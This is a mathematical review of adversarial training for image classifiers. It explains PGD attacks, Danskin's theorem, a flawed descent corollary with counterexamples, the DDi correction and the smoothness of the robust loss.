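# Convergence of adversarial training when the attack is only approximately solved

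## What does adversarial training minimise, and how does the algorithm go about it?

Adversarial training trains a neural network to keep giving the right answer when someone has altered its input slightly to fool it. These altered inputs are called adversarial examples. They look ordinary to a person and differ very little from an input that the network classifies correctly, but the network gets them wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first described them in deep networks, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to each image that would produce a chosen wrong label, and for every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see by eye. In one set of pictures, the image classifier AlexNet labelled every altered photograph "ostrich". The introduction to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*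 (2026) briefly lists later work on attacks, defences and explanations.

The obvious remedy is to generate such examples during training and give them to the network with their correct labels. Szegedy and colleagues tried this with a continually refreshed pool of adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, greatly reduced the computation by using a one-step attack, and trained on an equal mix of clean and altered inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the form that is now standard. They trained on altered inputs alone and stated the problem that training is supposed to solve.

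### The objective

Take a training set of n examples. The input xᵢ is, say, an image written as a list of pixel values, and yᵢ is its correct label. The symbol θ stands for the weights, all the adjustable numbers in the network. A perturbation δ is a list of changes, one per pixel. The perturbation set S contains every δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε, so the radius ε caps how far any single pixel may move. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network with weights θ does on input x with label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Write fᵢ(θ, δ) for L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ), the loss on example i with the perturbation δ added. The robust loss is then

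```
φ(θ) = average over i of [ max over δ in S of fᵢ(θ, δ) ]
```

and training aims at weights that make φ(θ) as small as possible. (Mądry and colleagues average over the whole distribution of possible data; in practice one has a finite sample.) The inner maximisation comes first: with the weights fixed, find for each example the allowed change that hurts most. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights against those worst cases.

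This objective is attractive because a low value provides a guarantee. If the worst-case cross-entropy on an example is below log 2 (about 0.69), the correct label keeps more than half the probability under every allowed change, so no attack within S can succeed on that example. Below, f(θ, δ) appears without its subscript where the argument needs only one example.

### Slopes, peaks and kinks

The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one per variable, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. A descent direction is one in which every sufficiently small step lowers the function. Minus the gradient is a descent direction wherever the gradient exists and is not zero. A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero, such as the bottom of a valley, the top of a hill, or a saddle, where the function rises in one direction and falls in another. Some functions have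 kinks, where several slopes meet and no single gradient exists. A kink is stationary if some weighted average of the gradients meeting there is zero, or equivalently if zero lies in their convex hull. For example, the tip of a V is stationary because the slopes −1 and +1 average to zero.

A local maximum is at least as high as everything near it, and a global maximum is at least as high as everything in the allowed set. For a concave function, whose graph never dips below the straight line joining two of its points, every local maximum is also global, so walking uphill with suitable steps leads to a global maximum. A nonconcave function can have many separate local maxima, and walking uphill may end at one that is lower than the global maximum.

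### One iteration of training

The attacks in common use all climb the loss as a function of δ. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss by its linear approximation around the clean input. Each pixel then contributes separately, and the best move for each is the full ε in the direction of its slope:

```
FGSM:  δ = ε · sign(∇δ f(θ, 0))
```

FGSM stands for fast gradient sign method. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, it gives the exact worst case, because the sign of the slope is the same everywhere in S. In a deep network the slopes change on the way to the edge of the set. The PGD attack of Mądry and colleagues therefore takes shorter steps of size α, recomputes the slopes after each one, and clips the result back into S:

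```
PGD:   δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇δ f(θ, δ)) )
       clip(v) = max( min(v, ε), −ε ),  pixel by pixel
```

PGD stands for projected gradient descent, a misnomer because the attack ascends the loss, as Cevher (2023) points out in his lecture *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*. The projection is the clipping step, which moves δ to the nearest point of S. Using only the sign of the gradient discards how steep each slope is. Even so, *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that sign steps made a slightly stronger attack than raw gradient steps on an adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. After seven steps, 86.9% of the pixel changes were at the boundary ±ε with sign steps, against 59.1% with raw gradients.

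A full iteration of training goes like this.

1. Draw a small batch of training examples, and for each one pick a starting δ at random within S.
2. Run the PGD attack for K steps with the weights fixed, clipping after every step.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked input x + δ. This calculation treats δ as a constant, as if the altered image had been in the training set all along.
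4. Average these gradients over the batch and move the weights a distance set by the step size η in the opposite direction.

```
repeat
    draw a batch B of training examples
    G ← 0
    for each (x, y) in B
        δ ← random point of S
        repeat K times
            δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇δ L(θ, x + δ, y)) )
        G ← G + ∇θ L(θ, x + δ, y)        # δ held fixed
    θ ← θ − (η / size of B) · G
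```

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 on a 0 to 255 pixel scale, with seven steps of size 2. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, they used ε = 0.3 and forty steps of size 0.01. They saw no benefit in restarting the attack within a batch, because each example gets a new random start the next time it appears. The CIFAR-10 setting needs eight gradient computations per weight update, compared with one in ordinary training.

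### The robust loss, the algorithmic loss and the update

This loop evaluates the loss only at the perturbation the attack returns, so it never computes φ(θ). That perturbation is written A(θ) because it depends on the current weights. The algorithmic loss is g(θ) = f(θ, A(θ)), averaged over the examples and, if the start is random, over the starts. Because A(θ) lies in S, g cannot exceed φ. The difference φ(θ) − g(θ) is the value gap τ.

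Training against a one-step attack can lower the algorithmic loss while leaving the robust loss very high. This happened when Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network against FGSM alone. The network correctly classified 90.3% of clean test images and 95.1% of FGSM-altered ones, but 0.0% of those altered by seven-step PGD.

The direction in which the weights move is a further object, distinct from the gradients of both φ and g. Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, write out the gradient of g for an attack that responds smoothly to the weights:

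```
∇g(θ) = ∇θ f(θ, A(θ)) + DA(θ) · ∇δ f(θ, A(θ))
```

The matrix DA(θ) describes how the attack's output changes with the weights. The whole expression is the total gradient. Standard adversarial training uses only its first term, the partial gradient.

A one-dimensional example shows how far apart the objects can be. Let θ be a single weight between 0 and 1, let δ range over [−1, 1], and let f(θ, δ) = ½(θ − 1)² + θδ − ½δ². The δ that maximises f is θ. An attack that starts at δ = 0 and takes one plain gradient step of size ½ reaches δ = θ/2.

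| Object | Slope in θ | Zero at |
|---|---|---|
| robust loss φ | 2θ − 1 | 0.500 |
| algorithmic loss g | 1.75θ − 1 | 0.571 |
| partial gradient used for the update | 1.5θ − 1 | 0.667 |

With a small step size η, the loop settles at θ = 0.667, which is not a stationary point of φ or g. A better attack brings the three zeros closer together. With an attack step of 0.9 the loop settles at 0.526, and with a step of 1, which solves the inner problem exactly, all three are at 0.5.

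Goodfellow and colleagues noticed early that sign steps change this picture. The derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so the extra term in the total gradient vanishes for FGSM. The same is true of PGD with sign steps from a given start, because its output stays the same when the weights change slightly, until some slope changes sign and the output jumps. Between jumps, the partial gradient is the gradient of g. At a jump, g can increase suddenly, so following its gradient does not guarantee that g goes down.

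The usual argument that the partial gradient nevertheless lowers φ relies on Danskin's theorem, a classical result about the derivatives of maxima. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that this argument can fail even with a perfect attack.

### How an attack falls short

The simplest way for the attack to fall short is to take too few steps. Yang and colleagues recorded their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy at each step of the attack. It was 65.51% after one step, 46.74% after three and 43.19% after seven, with the seventh step lowering it by only about a quarter of a point. Seven steps can still be too few despite this levelling off. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 50.0% accuracy against the seven-step attack it trained on and 45.8% against twenty steps. Part of the reason is that seven steps of 2 move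 a pixel by at most 14, so a pixel that starts at −8 cannot move the 16 needed to reach +8. The MNIST settings have the same limit, since forty steps of 0.01 cover at most 0.4 of a range 0.6 wide.

An attack can also end at a local maximum below the global one, however many steps it takes. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points and found many distinct local maxima, about as far apart as random points of S. The loss dipped along the line between two of them, so it is not concave. Restarts therefore strengthen the attack. Their MNIST network's accuracy was 91.8% against one run of 100 steps, 90.4% against twenty runs of 40 steps, and 89.3% against twenty runs of 100 steps.

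Even an attack that maximises its loss perfectly can fail if the loss is not the one of interest. People care about whether the label flips, and Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy need not flip it. Cevher's lecture gives an example with four classes, in which the correct class is listed first and the attack can produce either the probabilities (0.49, 0.51, 0, 0) or (0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25). The first is a misclassification with cross-entropy 0.71. The second is still classified correctly but has cross-entropy 1.35, so an attack on cross-entropy picks it and misses the adversarial example. Robey and colleagues propose that the attack maximise the margin instead, which is the largest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one. Unlike stopping early or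 finding a low peak, this failure can occur with τ = 0. A low φ still guarantees robustness, but a high φ does not prove that an adversarial example exists.

Maximising a nonconcave function is NP-hard in general, as Fiez and colleagues note, meaning that no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time. Gradient steps use only local slopes, so they can stop at a point that no small step improves, even if it is far below the maximum. FOSC, the measure of attack quality in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021), tests for this local condition. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, though, and the problem may be easier for trained networks. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 restarts on each of several images and found final losses in a narrow band with no outliers. They took this as evidence that the inner problem is tractable in practice, while granting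 that isolated higher peaks could exist. Random starts would be unlikely to find a small peak, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values.

### The question, and what a positive answer would be worth

The loop produces a sequence of weights θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, …. As the number of updates grows, these weights may approach stationary points of φ, stationary points of g, or neither. An intermediate possibility is that they reach a region where φ is nearly level, and more nearly level the better the attack. Mądry and colleagues observed that the loss on attacked training inputs fell steadily during training and concluded that they were solving the min-max problem. But the loss they plotted is g, which can fall in any of these cases.

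Reaching a stationary point of φ does not guarantee a low φ, since saddle points and local minima where φ is high are also stationary. Even the lowest attainable φ may be high if the network is too small. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks ended up predicting one fixed class for every image. If such a network's output does not depend on its input at all, no perturbation changes the loss, so every δ is a global maximum and any attack solves the inner problem perfectly. The value gap is then zero, but with ten equally common classes the accuracy is only 10%.

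The robust loss is also an average over training examples. In results that Cevher reproduces, a CIFAR-10 network trained with ten-step PGD had 46.74% accuracy on attacked test images at its best checkpoint and 39.90% at the end of training. Robey and colleagues attribute this decline, known as robust overfitting, to using cross-entropy in the attack.

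## Does a gradient step at the worst-case input lower the robust loss?

Suppose the attack is perfect, so the value gap τ is zero, and the weights take a step against the partial gradient at the δ it returns. A small enough step lowers the loss at that δ. But the robust loss is the largest loss over the whole perturbation set, so if several perturbations shared the maximum before the step, the step may raise the loss at one of the others and therefore raise the robust loss. Danskin's theorem gives the rate at which the robust loss changes.

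### Danskin's theorem

Mądry and colleagues state the theorem in an appendix, under three conditions. The perturbation set S must be nonempty and compact, which here means closed and bounded, as the box from −ε to ε is. For every δ, the loss f(θ, δ) must be differentiable in the weights. And the weight gradient ∇θ f(θ, δ) must vary continuously with θ and δ together. Write S*(θ) for the set of all maximisers, the perturbations at which the loss equals φ(θ). Then φ has a one-sided derivative in every direction d:

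```
φ′(θ; d) = limit of [ φ(θ + t·d) − φ(θ) ] / t,  as t shrinks to 0 from above
         = max over δ in S*(θ) of  d · ∇θ f(θ, δ)
```

The dot denotes the dot product, which multiplies matching entries of two lists of numbers and adds the results. The left-hand side is the slope of φ at θ when moving in direction d. If it is negative, d is a descent direction.

The formula holds because φ(θ) is the largest value of f(θ, δ) over all δ. A tiny step in the weights cannot make a value well below the maximum overtake it, so only the δ that attain the maximum at θ matter. For each of these, f changes at the rate d·∇θ f(θ, δ), and the one whose value rises fastest, or falls slowest, gives the new maximum.

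If only one δ attains the maximum, the formula has a single term, so φ has an ordinary gradient equal to ∇θ f(θ, δ) at that maximiser. Computing this gradient doesn't require working out how the maximiser moves when the weights change. In the earlier one-weight example, the partial gradient at the maximiser δ = θ is 2θ − 1, which is the slope of φ.

A unique maximiser is sufficient for this but not necessary. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training (2020)*, a paper on image generators trained against a second network, points out that Danskin's assumptions guarantee only directional derivatives. Its own theorem assumes instead that the maximum φ has a gradient. Wherever that holds, the gradient of f(·, δ*) at θ equals the gradient of φ for every maximiser δ*, because f(·, δ*) never exceeds φ and equals it at θ. The difference φ − f(·, δ*) therefore has a minimum at θ, so its gradient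 there must be zero.

Where the maximisers yield different gradients, φ has a kink, and the convex hull of those gradients takes the place of a single gradient. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features (2019)* quotes the version of the theorem for losses that are convex in the weights. In that case the hull is the subdifferential of φ, the set of slopes of all the planes that touch the graph at θ and never rise above it. Each of these slopes is a subgradient, so the gradient at any one maximiser is a subgradient. Network losses are not convex in the weights, but *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness (2023)* gives a more general version that requires neither convexity nor smoothness. It also notes that a δ short of the maximum may yield a zero vector where φ is not flat, which would stop training prematurely.

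The negative of a subgradient is not always a descent direction, and the faulty step in the literature is to assume that it is.

### The faulty corollary

Mądry and colleagues derive from the theorem a corollary about a single maximiser δ̄. As long as the gradient h = ∇θ f(θ, δ̄) is not zero, they claim, −h is a descent direction for φ. Their proof applies Danskin's formula to the direction h:

```
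φ′(θ; h) = max over δ in S*(θ) of  h · ∇θ f(θ, δ)  ≥  h · h  =  ‖h‖²  >  0
```

The inequality holds because δ̄ is itself one of the maximisers. The calculation is correct, and it proves that φ rises along +h. Mądry and colleagues conclude that φ falls along −h, which would follow if φ were differentiable, because the slopes in opposite directions would then be negatives of each other. One-sided derivatives have no such property. At the tip of a V, the slope is +1 in both directions. Applying the formula to −h itself gives

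```
φ′(θ; −h) = − ( min over δ in S*(θ) of  h · ∇θ f(θ, δ) )
```

The slope along −h is negative only if the gradient at every maximiser has a positive dot product with h, but the proof bounds only the largest of these dot products.

The same reasoning is valid for a minimum. *A Tale of Evil Twins (2019)*, which compares tampering with inputs to tampering with models, applies Danskin's theorem to the smallest loss over a set of inputs. The one-sided derivative is then the smallest dot product over all minimisers, so a single minimiser with a value of −‖h‖² makes it negative. Lowering any one of several tied minima lowers the minimum, but a maximum falls only if all the tied maxima are lowered at once.

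Other papers repeated the claim or something close to it. *TEAM (2020)*, which proposes an attack based on Taylor expansion, restates it almost word for word for continuously differentiable losses. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models (2019)* equates the gradient of the maximum with the gradient at the optimum without mentioning that the maximisers have to agree. It notes that the theorem does not strictly apply to PGD, which solves the inner problem only approximately, and relies instead on the good results of adversarial training in practice. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning (2020)* calls the theorem the theoretical foundation of adversarial training. Its attacker chooses a probability distribution over perturbations, and because the set of distributions may not be compact, the paper adds assumptions to obtain a similar result.

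### Two counterexamples

Latorre and colleagues published the correction at the ICLR conference in 2023. The simplest counterexample, which Cevher, one of the co-authors, uses in his lecture, has a single weight:

```
f(θ, δ) = θδ,  with δ in [−1, 1],   so   φ(θ) = |θ|
```

At θ = 0 the loss is zero for every δ, so every δ in the interval is a maximiser. Take δ = 1. The gradient with respect to θ is 1, so by the corollary decreasing θ should lower φ. But a step of size t gives θ = −t, which raises φ from 0 to t. Every other nonzero δ also gives a step that raises φ.

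This example settles the logic, but a practitioner could shrug it off. At θ = 0 the robust loss is already at its minimum, so no descent direction exists and there is nothing for training to miss. A more troublesome example needs a point that is not stationary. Take two weights, θ = (θ₁, θ₂), and

```
f(θ, δ) = θ₂ + ½θ₁ + (3/2)·δ·θ₁,  with δ in [−1, 1]
φ(θ)   = θ₂ + ½θ₁ + (3/2)·|θ₁|
```

The robust loss equals θ₂ + 2θ₁ when θ₁ is positive and θ₂ − θ₁ when it is negative. At θ = (0, 0) every δ is again a maximiser. The weight gradient at δ is (½ + (3/2)δ, 1), so δ = 1 gives (2, 1) and δ = −1 gives (−1, 1). Their convex hull is the segment joining these two points. It does not contain zero, so the point is not stationary, and its shortest vector is (0, 1). Starting from φ = 0, a step of size t has these effects:

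| Step against | New weights | New value of φ |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the gradient at δ = 1 | (−2t, −t) | t |
| (−1, 1), the gradient at δ = −1 | (t, −t) | t |
| (0, 1), the shortest vector in the hull | (0, −t) | −t |

Both end points of the perturbation set solve the attack exactly, yet a gradient step at either one raises the robust loss, while a direction between the two lowers it. A smaller learning rate does not help, because φ is made of straight pieces that meet at the starting point, so the loss rises by t for every learning rate t. Latorre and colleagues stress that the robust loss in their own counterexample can also increase regardless of the learning rate.

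In this example, the corollary's conclusion holds for maximisers δ between −2/3 and 1/3, which is half of the interval. The loss at θ = (0, 0) does not vary with δ, so a PGD attack would stay at its random starting point. The resulting step would lower φ in half of the runs and raise it in the other half.

### Danskin's Descent Direction

Read correctly, the theorem also gives a remedy, which is to step in the steepest descent direction. This is the unit vector d that minimises the largest value of d·∇θ f(θ, δ) over the maximisers δ. Let v be the shortest vector in the convex hull of the maximisers' gradients. If v is not zero, the steepest descent direction is −v/‖v‖.

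Every vector u in the hull satisfies u·v ≥ ‖v‖², because otherwise moving from v a little way towards u would stay within the hull and give a shorter vector. So the loss at every maximiser falls at a rate of at least ‖v‖² along −v, and φ′(θ; −v) = −‖v‖². No direction d of length one has a slope below −‖v‖, because v is in the hull and so the slope is at least d·v ≥ −‖v‖. If v is zero, θ is a stationary point.

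Computing v exactly would require all the maximisers, of which there may be infinitely many. Latorre and colleagues' method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), works with a finite number M of them:

1. Attack the batch M times, which gives M perturbed versions of it.
2. Compute the weight gradient of the loss on each version, g₁ to g_M.
3. Find the non-negative numbers α₁ to α_M, adding up to one, that make the combination α₁g₁ + … + α_M g_M as short as possible.
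4. Move the weights against this combination.

The third step is a small problem because it needs only the dot products between the M gradients. In the two-weight example, if the attacks return δ = 1 and δ = −1, then α = 1/3 and 2/3, and the combined gradient is (0, 1).

In his doctoral thesis, *Robust Training and Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Latorre Gomez (2023) calls this the first theoretically correct descent method for adversarial training. The method is correct as long as the M attacks find enough of the tied maximisers. If both attacks return δ = 1, the method gives (2, 1) again and the loss goes up. With random starts in the two-weight example, the chance of a step that raises φ is 1/2 for one attack, 5/36 (about 14%) for two, and about 0.4% for five. The perturbation in that example is a single number, whereas an image perturbation has thousands of entries, so a few attacks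 may find a much smaller share of its maximisers.

Weak attacks cause a different problem, because the shortest combination gives more weight to shorter gradients. Suppose one attack reaches a high loss with gradient (1, 0), and another reaches a much lower loss with gradient (0, 0.1). The shortest combination is about (0.01, 0.1), which points almost entirely along the weak attack's gradient. A step against this combination lowers the high loss only a tenth as fast as a step of the same length against (1, 0). The theorem requires a combination of gradients at maximisers, and including attacks that fall short of the maximum can make the step less effective at lowering the highest loss.

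### What the experiments found

Latorre and colleagues tested DDi on a synthetic adversarial training problem and on CIFAR-10. The synthetic problem has only two weights, so each method's path can be drawn on a contour plot of the robust loss. They ran DDi and ordinary PGD training on it for 50 iterations and found that DDi gave better directions. For CIFAR-10, Cevher's lecture plots the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, over 200 epochs (passes through the training set) for both methods.

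The gain on CIFAR-10 is narrow. Latorre and colleagues report that robustness rises more steeply early in training than with PGD, and that training is more stable. The abstract of the accepted version limits the early gain to networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using averages over the current batch. The abstract in the conference listing omits this restriction. Latorre and colleagues also report that ordinary PGD training still performs better for networks that combine batch normalisation with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, and that current theory cannot explain why.

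Part of the restriction fits the theory. Danskin's theorem requires a loss that is differentiable in the weights, and ReLU units break that condition, as the next section discusses. During training, batch normalisation makes the output for one image depend on the other images in the batch, so the maximum no longer splits into a separate problem for each image. These facts explain why DDi loses its guarantee, but not why PGD, which has no guarantee either, performs better.

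The comparison also doesn't explain why DDi helps where it does. DDi differs from PGD training both in running several attacks and in choosing the shortest combination of their gradients. A plain average of the same M gradients would be the natural control, since it uses the same attacks without the correction. DDi also needs more computation per update. With ten seven-step attacks, it takes eighty gradient computations instead of eight. A plot by epoch, like the one in the lecture, doesn't show that difference.

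Cevher himself concludes that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice. Among the works discussed here, only *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness (2024)* offers a later extension. It accepts the correction and describes in an appendix how DDi could theoretically be adapted to language models that classify text.

### How often do maximisers tie?

The corollary fails only where several maximisers have different weight gradients. Danskin's conditions make φ locally Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded within a small region around any point. By Rademacher's theorem, such a function has a gradient everywhere except on a set of zero volume. Wherever the gradient exists, all the maximisers have the same weight gradient. So the corollary is false in general, but its conclusion holds at almost every setting of the weights, and weights drawn at random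 will practically never be an exception.

Mądry and colleagues use the same kind of reasoning to set aside the kinks from ReLU and max-pooling units, arguing that training will never reach them because they occur on a set of measure zero. But training does not draw its weights at random. Minimising a maximum tends to lead towards ties, because each step lowers the loss at the current worst perturbation until another perturbation has an equal loss.

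In logistic regression, the worst case has an exact formula. With weights w and a label y of +1 or −1, the robust loss on one example is log(1 + exp(−y·w·x + ε‖w‖₁)), where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Each weight contributes a term ε|wⱼ|, which has the same kink at zero as |θ|. When wⱼ = 0, any allowed change to pixel j leaves the loss the same, so many perturbations are equally bad, but they give different weight gradients. Minimisation holds wⱼ at exactly zero whenever the data push on it less strongly than the ε term does. Something similar may happen in deeper networks. In the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, only 3 of the 32 filters in the first layer are in use, and each has a single nonzero weight.

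Near a tie, the maximiser is unique and the corollary's conclusion holds, but only for very small steps. Suppose perturbations a and b have losses f_a > f_b and weight gradients g_a and g_b. A step of size η against g_a changes the loss at b by about −η·(g_a·g_b). If the two gradients point in conflicting directions, so that g_a·g_b is negative, the loss at b goes up. To first order, φ ends higher than it started when

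```
η · ( −g_a · g_b )  >  f_a − f_b
```

In the two-weight example, at θ = (s, 0) with s small and positive, the unique maximiser is δ = 1. The loss there exceeds the loss at δ = −1 by 3s, and the dot product of the two gradients is −1, so any step larger than 3s raises φ. The set of weights where the two losses tie has zero volume, but with a fixed learning rate, steps can raise φ throughout a band of finite width around it. Training can spend a lot of time inside that band.

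The exact version of DDi does not help here because the maximiser is unique, so the hull contains only the ordinary gradient. A practical version can still help if its M attacks end at different local maxima with nearly equal losses, since it then mixes the gradients at those maxima before the losses tie exactly.

Near-ties in loss seem to be common in image networks, since Mądry and colleagues found many maxima of similar height by restarting PGD. The perturbations at these maxima were nearly perpendicular, but the outer problem depends on the angle between the weight gradients, which they did not measure. Very different perturbations of the same image may still produce similar weight gradients. Some ties are certainly harmless. In their MNIST network, a pixel that stays below a threshold has no effect on the first layer's output, so no allowed change to a dark enough pixel affects the loss.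 The weight gradient does not change either, because a ReLU unit that is off passes no gradient back.

Averaging over examples also dilutes the problem. Let G be the average of the gradients that perfect attacks return on n examples, and let φ be the average of their robust losses. Danskin's formula gives

```
φ′(θ; −G) = −‖G‖² + average over i of Cᵢ
Cᵢ = max over tied δ of  G · ( gᵢ − ∇θ fᵢ(θ, δ) )
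```

Here gᵢ is the gradient at the maximiser that the attack picked for example i. The penalty Cᵢ is never negative, and it is zero when example i has no tie. A single tied image in a batch of 128 contributes 1/128 of its penalty, and the step still lowers the batch's robust loss unless these contributions add up to more than ‖G‖². A step against the attacked gradient is most likely to fail near a stationary point of φ, which is where training is supposed to end up. When G shrinks to a tenth of its length, ‖G‖² falls to a hundredth, but the penalties may fall only to a tenth.

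A failed step need not do lasting damage. In the two-weight example, start at θ = (0.01, 0) with a step size of 0.1 and always use the gradient at the true maximiser:

| Step | Weights | φ | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | (0.01, 0) | 0.02 | δ = 1 |
| 1 | (−0.19, −0.1) | 0.09 | δ = −1 |
| 2 | (−0.09, −0.2) | −0.11 | δ = −1 |
| 3 | (0.01, −0.3) | −0.28 | δ = 1 |

The robust loss rises on the first step and falls on the next two. Three steps of the same size against (0, 1), the shortest vector in the hull at the tie, would have ended at the same weights, because the attack picked δ = 1 once and δ = −1 twice, matching the proportions of 1/3 and 2/3 that DDi would have computed. Ordinary training can thus do over several steps the averaging that DDi does in one, which may be why convergence does not require descent at every step.

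## How smooth is the robust loss as a function of the weights?

The standard guarantees for gradient descent assume a smooth loss. The word has a precise meaning here: for some number L, the gradients at any two settings of the weights differ by at most L times the distance between the settings. One step against the gradient of a smooth φ then satisfies

```
φ(θ − η∇φ(θ))  ≤  φ(θ) − η(1 − ηL/2)·‖∇φ(θ)‖²
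```

so every learning rate below 2/L lowers the loss until the gradient vanishes. At a kink no such L exists, because the gradients on its two sides stay a fixed distance apart however close the two points are. Tied maximisers with different weight gradients give φ kinks, so the guarantee depends on where those kinks lie and how sharp they are.

### Linear classifiers

Logistic regression shows where the kinks lie. The attacker raises the loss most by moving every pixel the full ε in the direction −y·sign(wⱼ), which produces the penalty ε‖w‖₁ in the formula from the previous section:

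```
φ(w) = log(1 + exp(−y·w·x + ε‖w‖₁))
```

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule that the penalty is ε times the dual of whatever norm limits the perturbation, applied to the weights. For the ℓ∞ box, which caps each pixel's change separately, the penalty is ε‖w‖₁, which has a kink wherever a weight is zero. For an ℓ2 ball, which caps the ordinary length of δ, it is ε‖w‖₂, which has a kink only where all the weights are zero.

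Their smallest example has one weight θ, the input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)), which falls as θ becomes more negative. The attacked input can lie anywhere from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. A positive θ makes 1 + ε the worst input and a negative θ makes 1 − ε the worst, so φ(θ) = log(1 + exp(θ + ε|θ|)). Its slopes at zero are ½(1 − ε) on the left and ½(1 + ε) on the right:

| ε | Slope left of θ = 0 | Slope right of θ = 0 | Where φ is lowest |
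|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | θ → −∞ |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | θ → −∞ |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 | θ = 0 |

With ε = 0.6, the kink has little effect on gradient descent, which moves left through it because the slopes on both sides are positive. With ε = 1.2, the attacker can change the sign of the input and so cause a misclassification at any nonzero weight. The minimum is then at the kink, where the weight is zero and the classifier gives both classes probability ½ for every input.

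Liu and colleagues prove that zero weights also minimise the robust loss for linear classifiers with K classes once ε is large enough. If ε is at least as large as the largest pixel value, the attacker can set every pixel to zero. A linear classifier without offsets then gives every class the same score, so the robust loss is at least log K for any weights, and zero weights achieve log K.

Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate never settles at a minimum of this kind. With ε = 1.2 and η = 0.1, the gradient is about 1.1 at a weight just above zero, so the weight moves left by about 0.11. The gradient there is about −0.1, so the weight moves back in about eleven steps of 0.01, and the cycle repeats. The gradient never approaches zero, although the weight stays as close to the minimiser as this learning rate allows.

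With many weights, the damage can add up. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study full-batch gradient descent on the logistic loss above, for data that a linear classifier can separate even under attack. On any one such dataset, the robust loss goes to zero at a rate of roughly 1/t for every constant learning rate, but no rate holds for all datasets at once. For any ε below 2 and any sufficiently large number of steps T, they construct a dataset on which the loss after T steps is still above a constant that depends only on ε, whatever the learning rate.

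The dataset has a single example with one pixel of value 2 and on the order of T⁴ pixels with tiny values. The attacker can reverse the tiny pixels, so their best weights are zero. Gradient descent keeps moving those weights back and forth across zero, where the loss has a kink, and each nonzero weight incurs a penalty of ε|wⱼ|. For large learning rates, the total penalty outweighs the progress on the one useful pixel. If training on this dataset continues forever, the loss rises infinitely often, whereas in ordinary logistic regression on separable data it eventually falls at every step.

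### A bound with a constant term

Deep networks have no such closed form. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the loss f(θ, δ) is itself smooth and ask what the maximisation does to it. Let Lθθ limit how fast the weight gradient of f changes with the weights, and let Lθx limit how fast it changes with the input. They then prove

```
‖∇φ(θ₁) − ∇φ(θ₂)‖  ≤  Lθθ·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2ε·Lθx
```

The proof takes one line of algebra. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be worst perturbations at θ₁ and θ₂, and add and subtract the gradient at the mixed point (θ₂, δ₁):

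```
∇φ(θ₁) − ∇φ(θ₂) =  [ ∇θ f(θ₁, δ₁) − ∇θ f(θ₂, δ₁) ]
                 + [ ∇θ f(θ₂, δ₁) − ∇θ f(θ₂, δ₂) ]
```

Only the weights change inside the upper bracket, so its length is at most Lθθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. The lower bracket has length at most 2εLθx, because only the perturbation changes there and any two perturbations in the set are at most 2ε apart in the norm that defines it. This second term does not shrink as θ₁ approaches θ₂, so the bound does not rule out a jump in the gradient.

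The one-weight example has the largest jump in slope that the 2εLθx term allows. Near θ = 0 the weight gradient is ½(1 + δ), so Lθx is ½ there. As θ crosses zero, the worst δ jumps from −ε to ε, so the slope of the robust loss jumps by ε, which equals 2εLθx.

Liu and colleagues also state a theorem about stochastic gradient descent run for T steps with learning rate 1/(Lθθ√T). For large T and any γ of at least 2, it gives an upper bound of 4/(γ² − 2γ + 4) on the probability that the gradient of φ is longer than γεLθx. However, the last inequality in their proof rearranges to a bound of 4/(γ − 2)², which is informative only when γ exceeds 4. The theorem also doesn't support their conclusion that gradients do not vanish in adversarial training, because it bounds the gradients only from above and so also holds for a run whose gradients go to zero. The one-weight example is better evidence that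 gradients can stay large, though they stay large there because training has already reached the minimum.

### When the worst perturbation moves continuously

Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, make a similar objection to the bound itself. An upper bound with a constant term doesn't prove that a function has kinks, because the smooth function θ² also satisfies such a bound, with any positive constant. The proof replaces ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ by its largest possible value and so ignores that δ₁ and δ₂ both depend on the weights. If the worst perturbation moves by at most C times the change in the weights, the lower bracket is at most C·Lθx·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖, the constant term disappears, and φ is smooth with L = Lθθ + C·Lθx.

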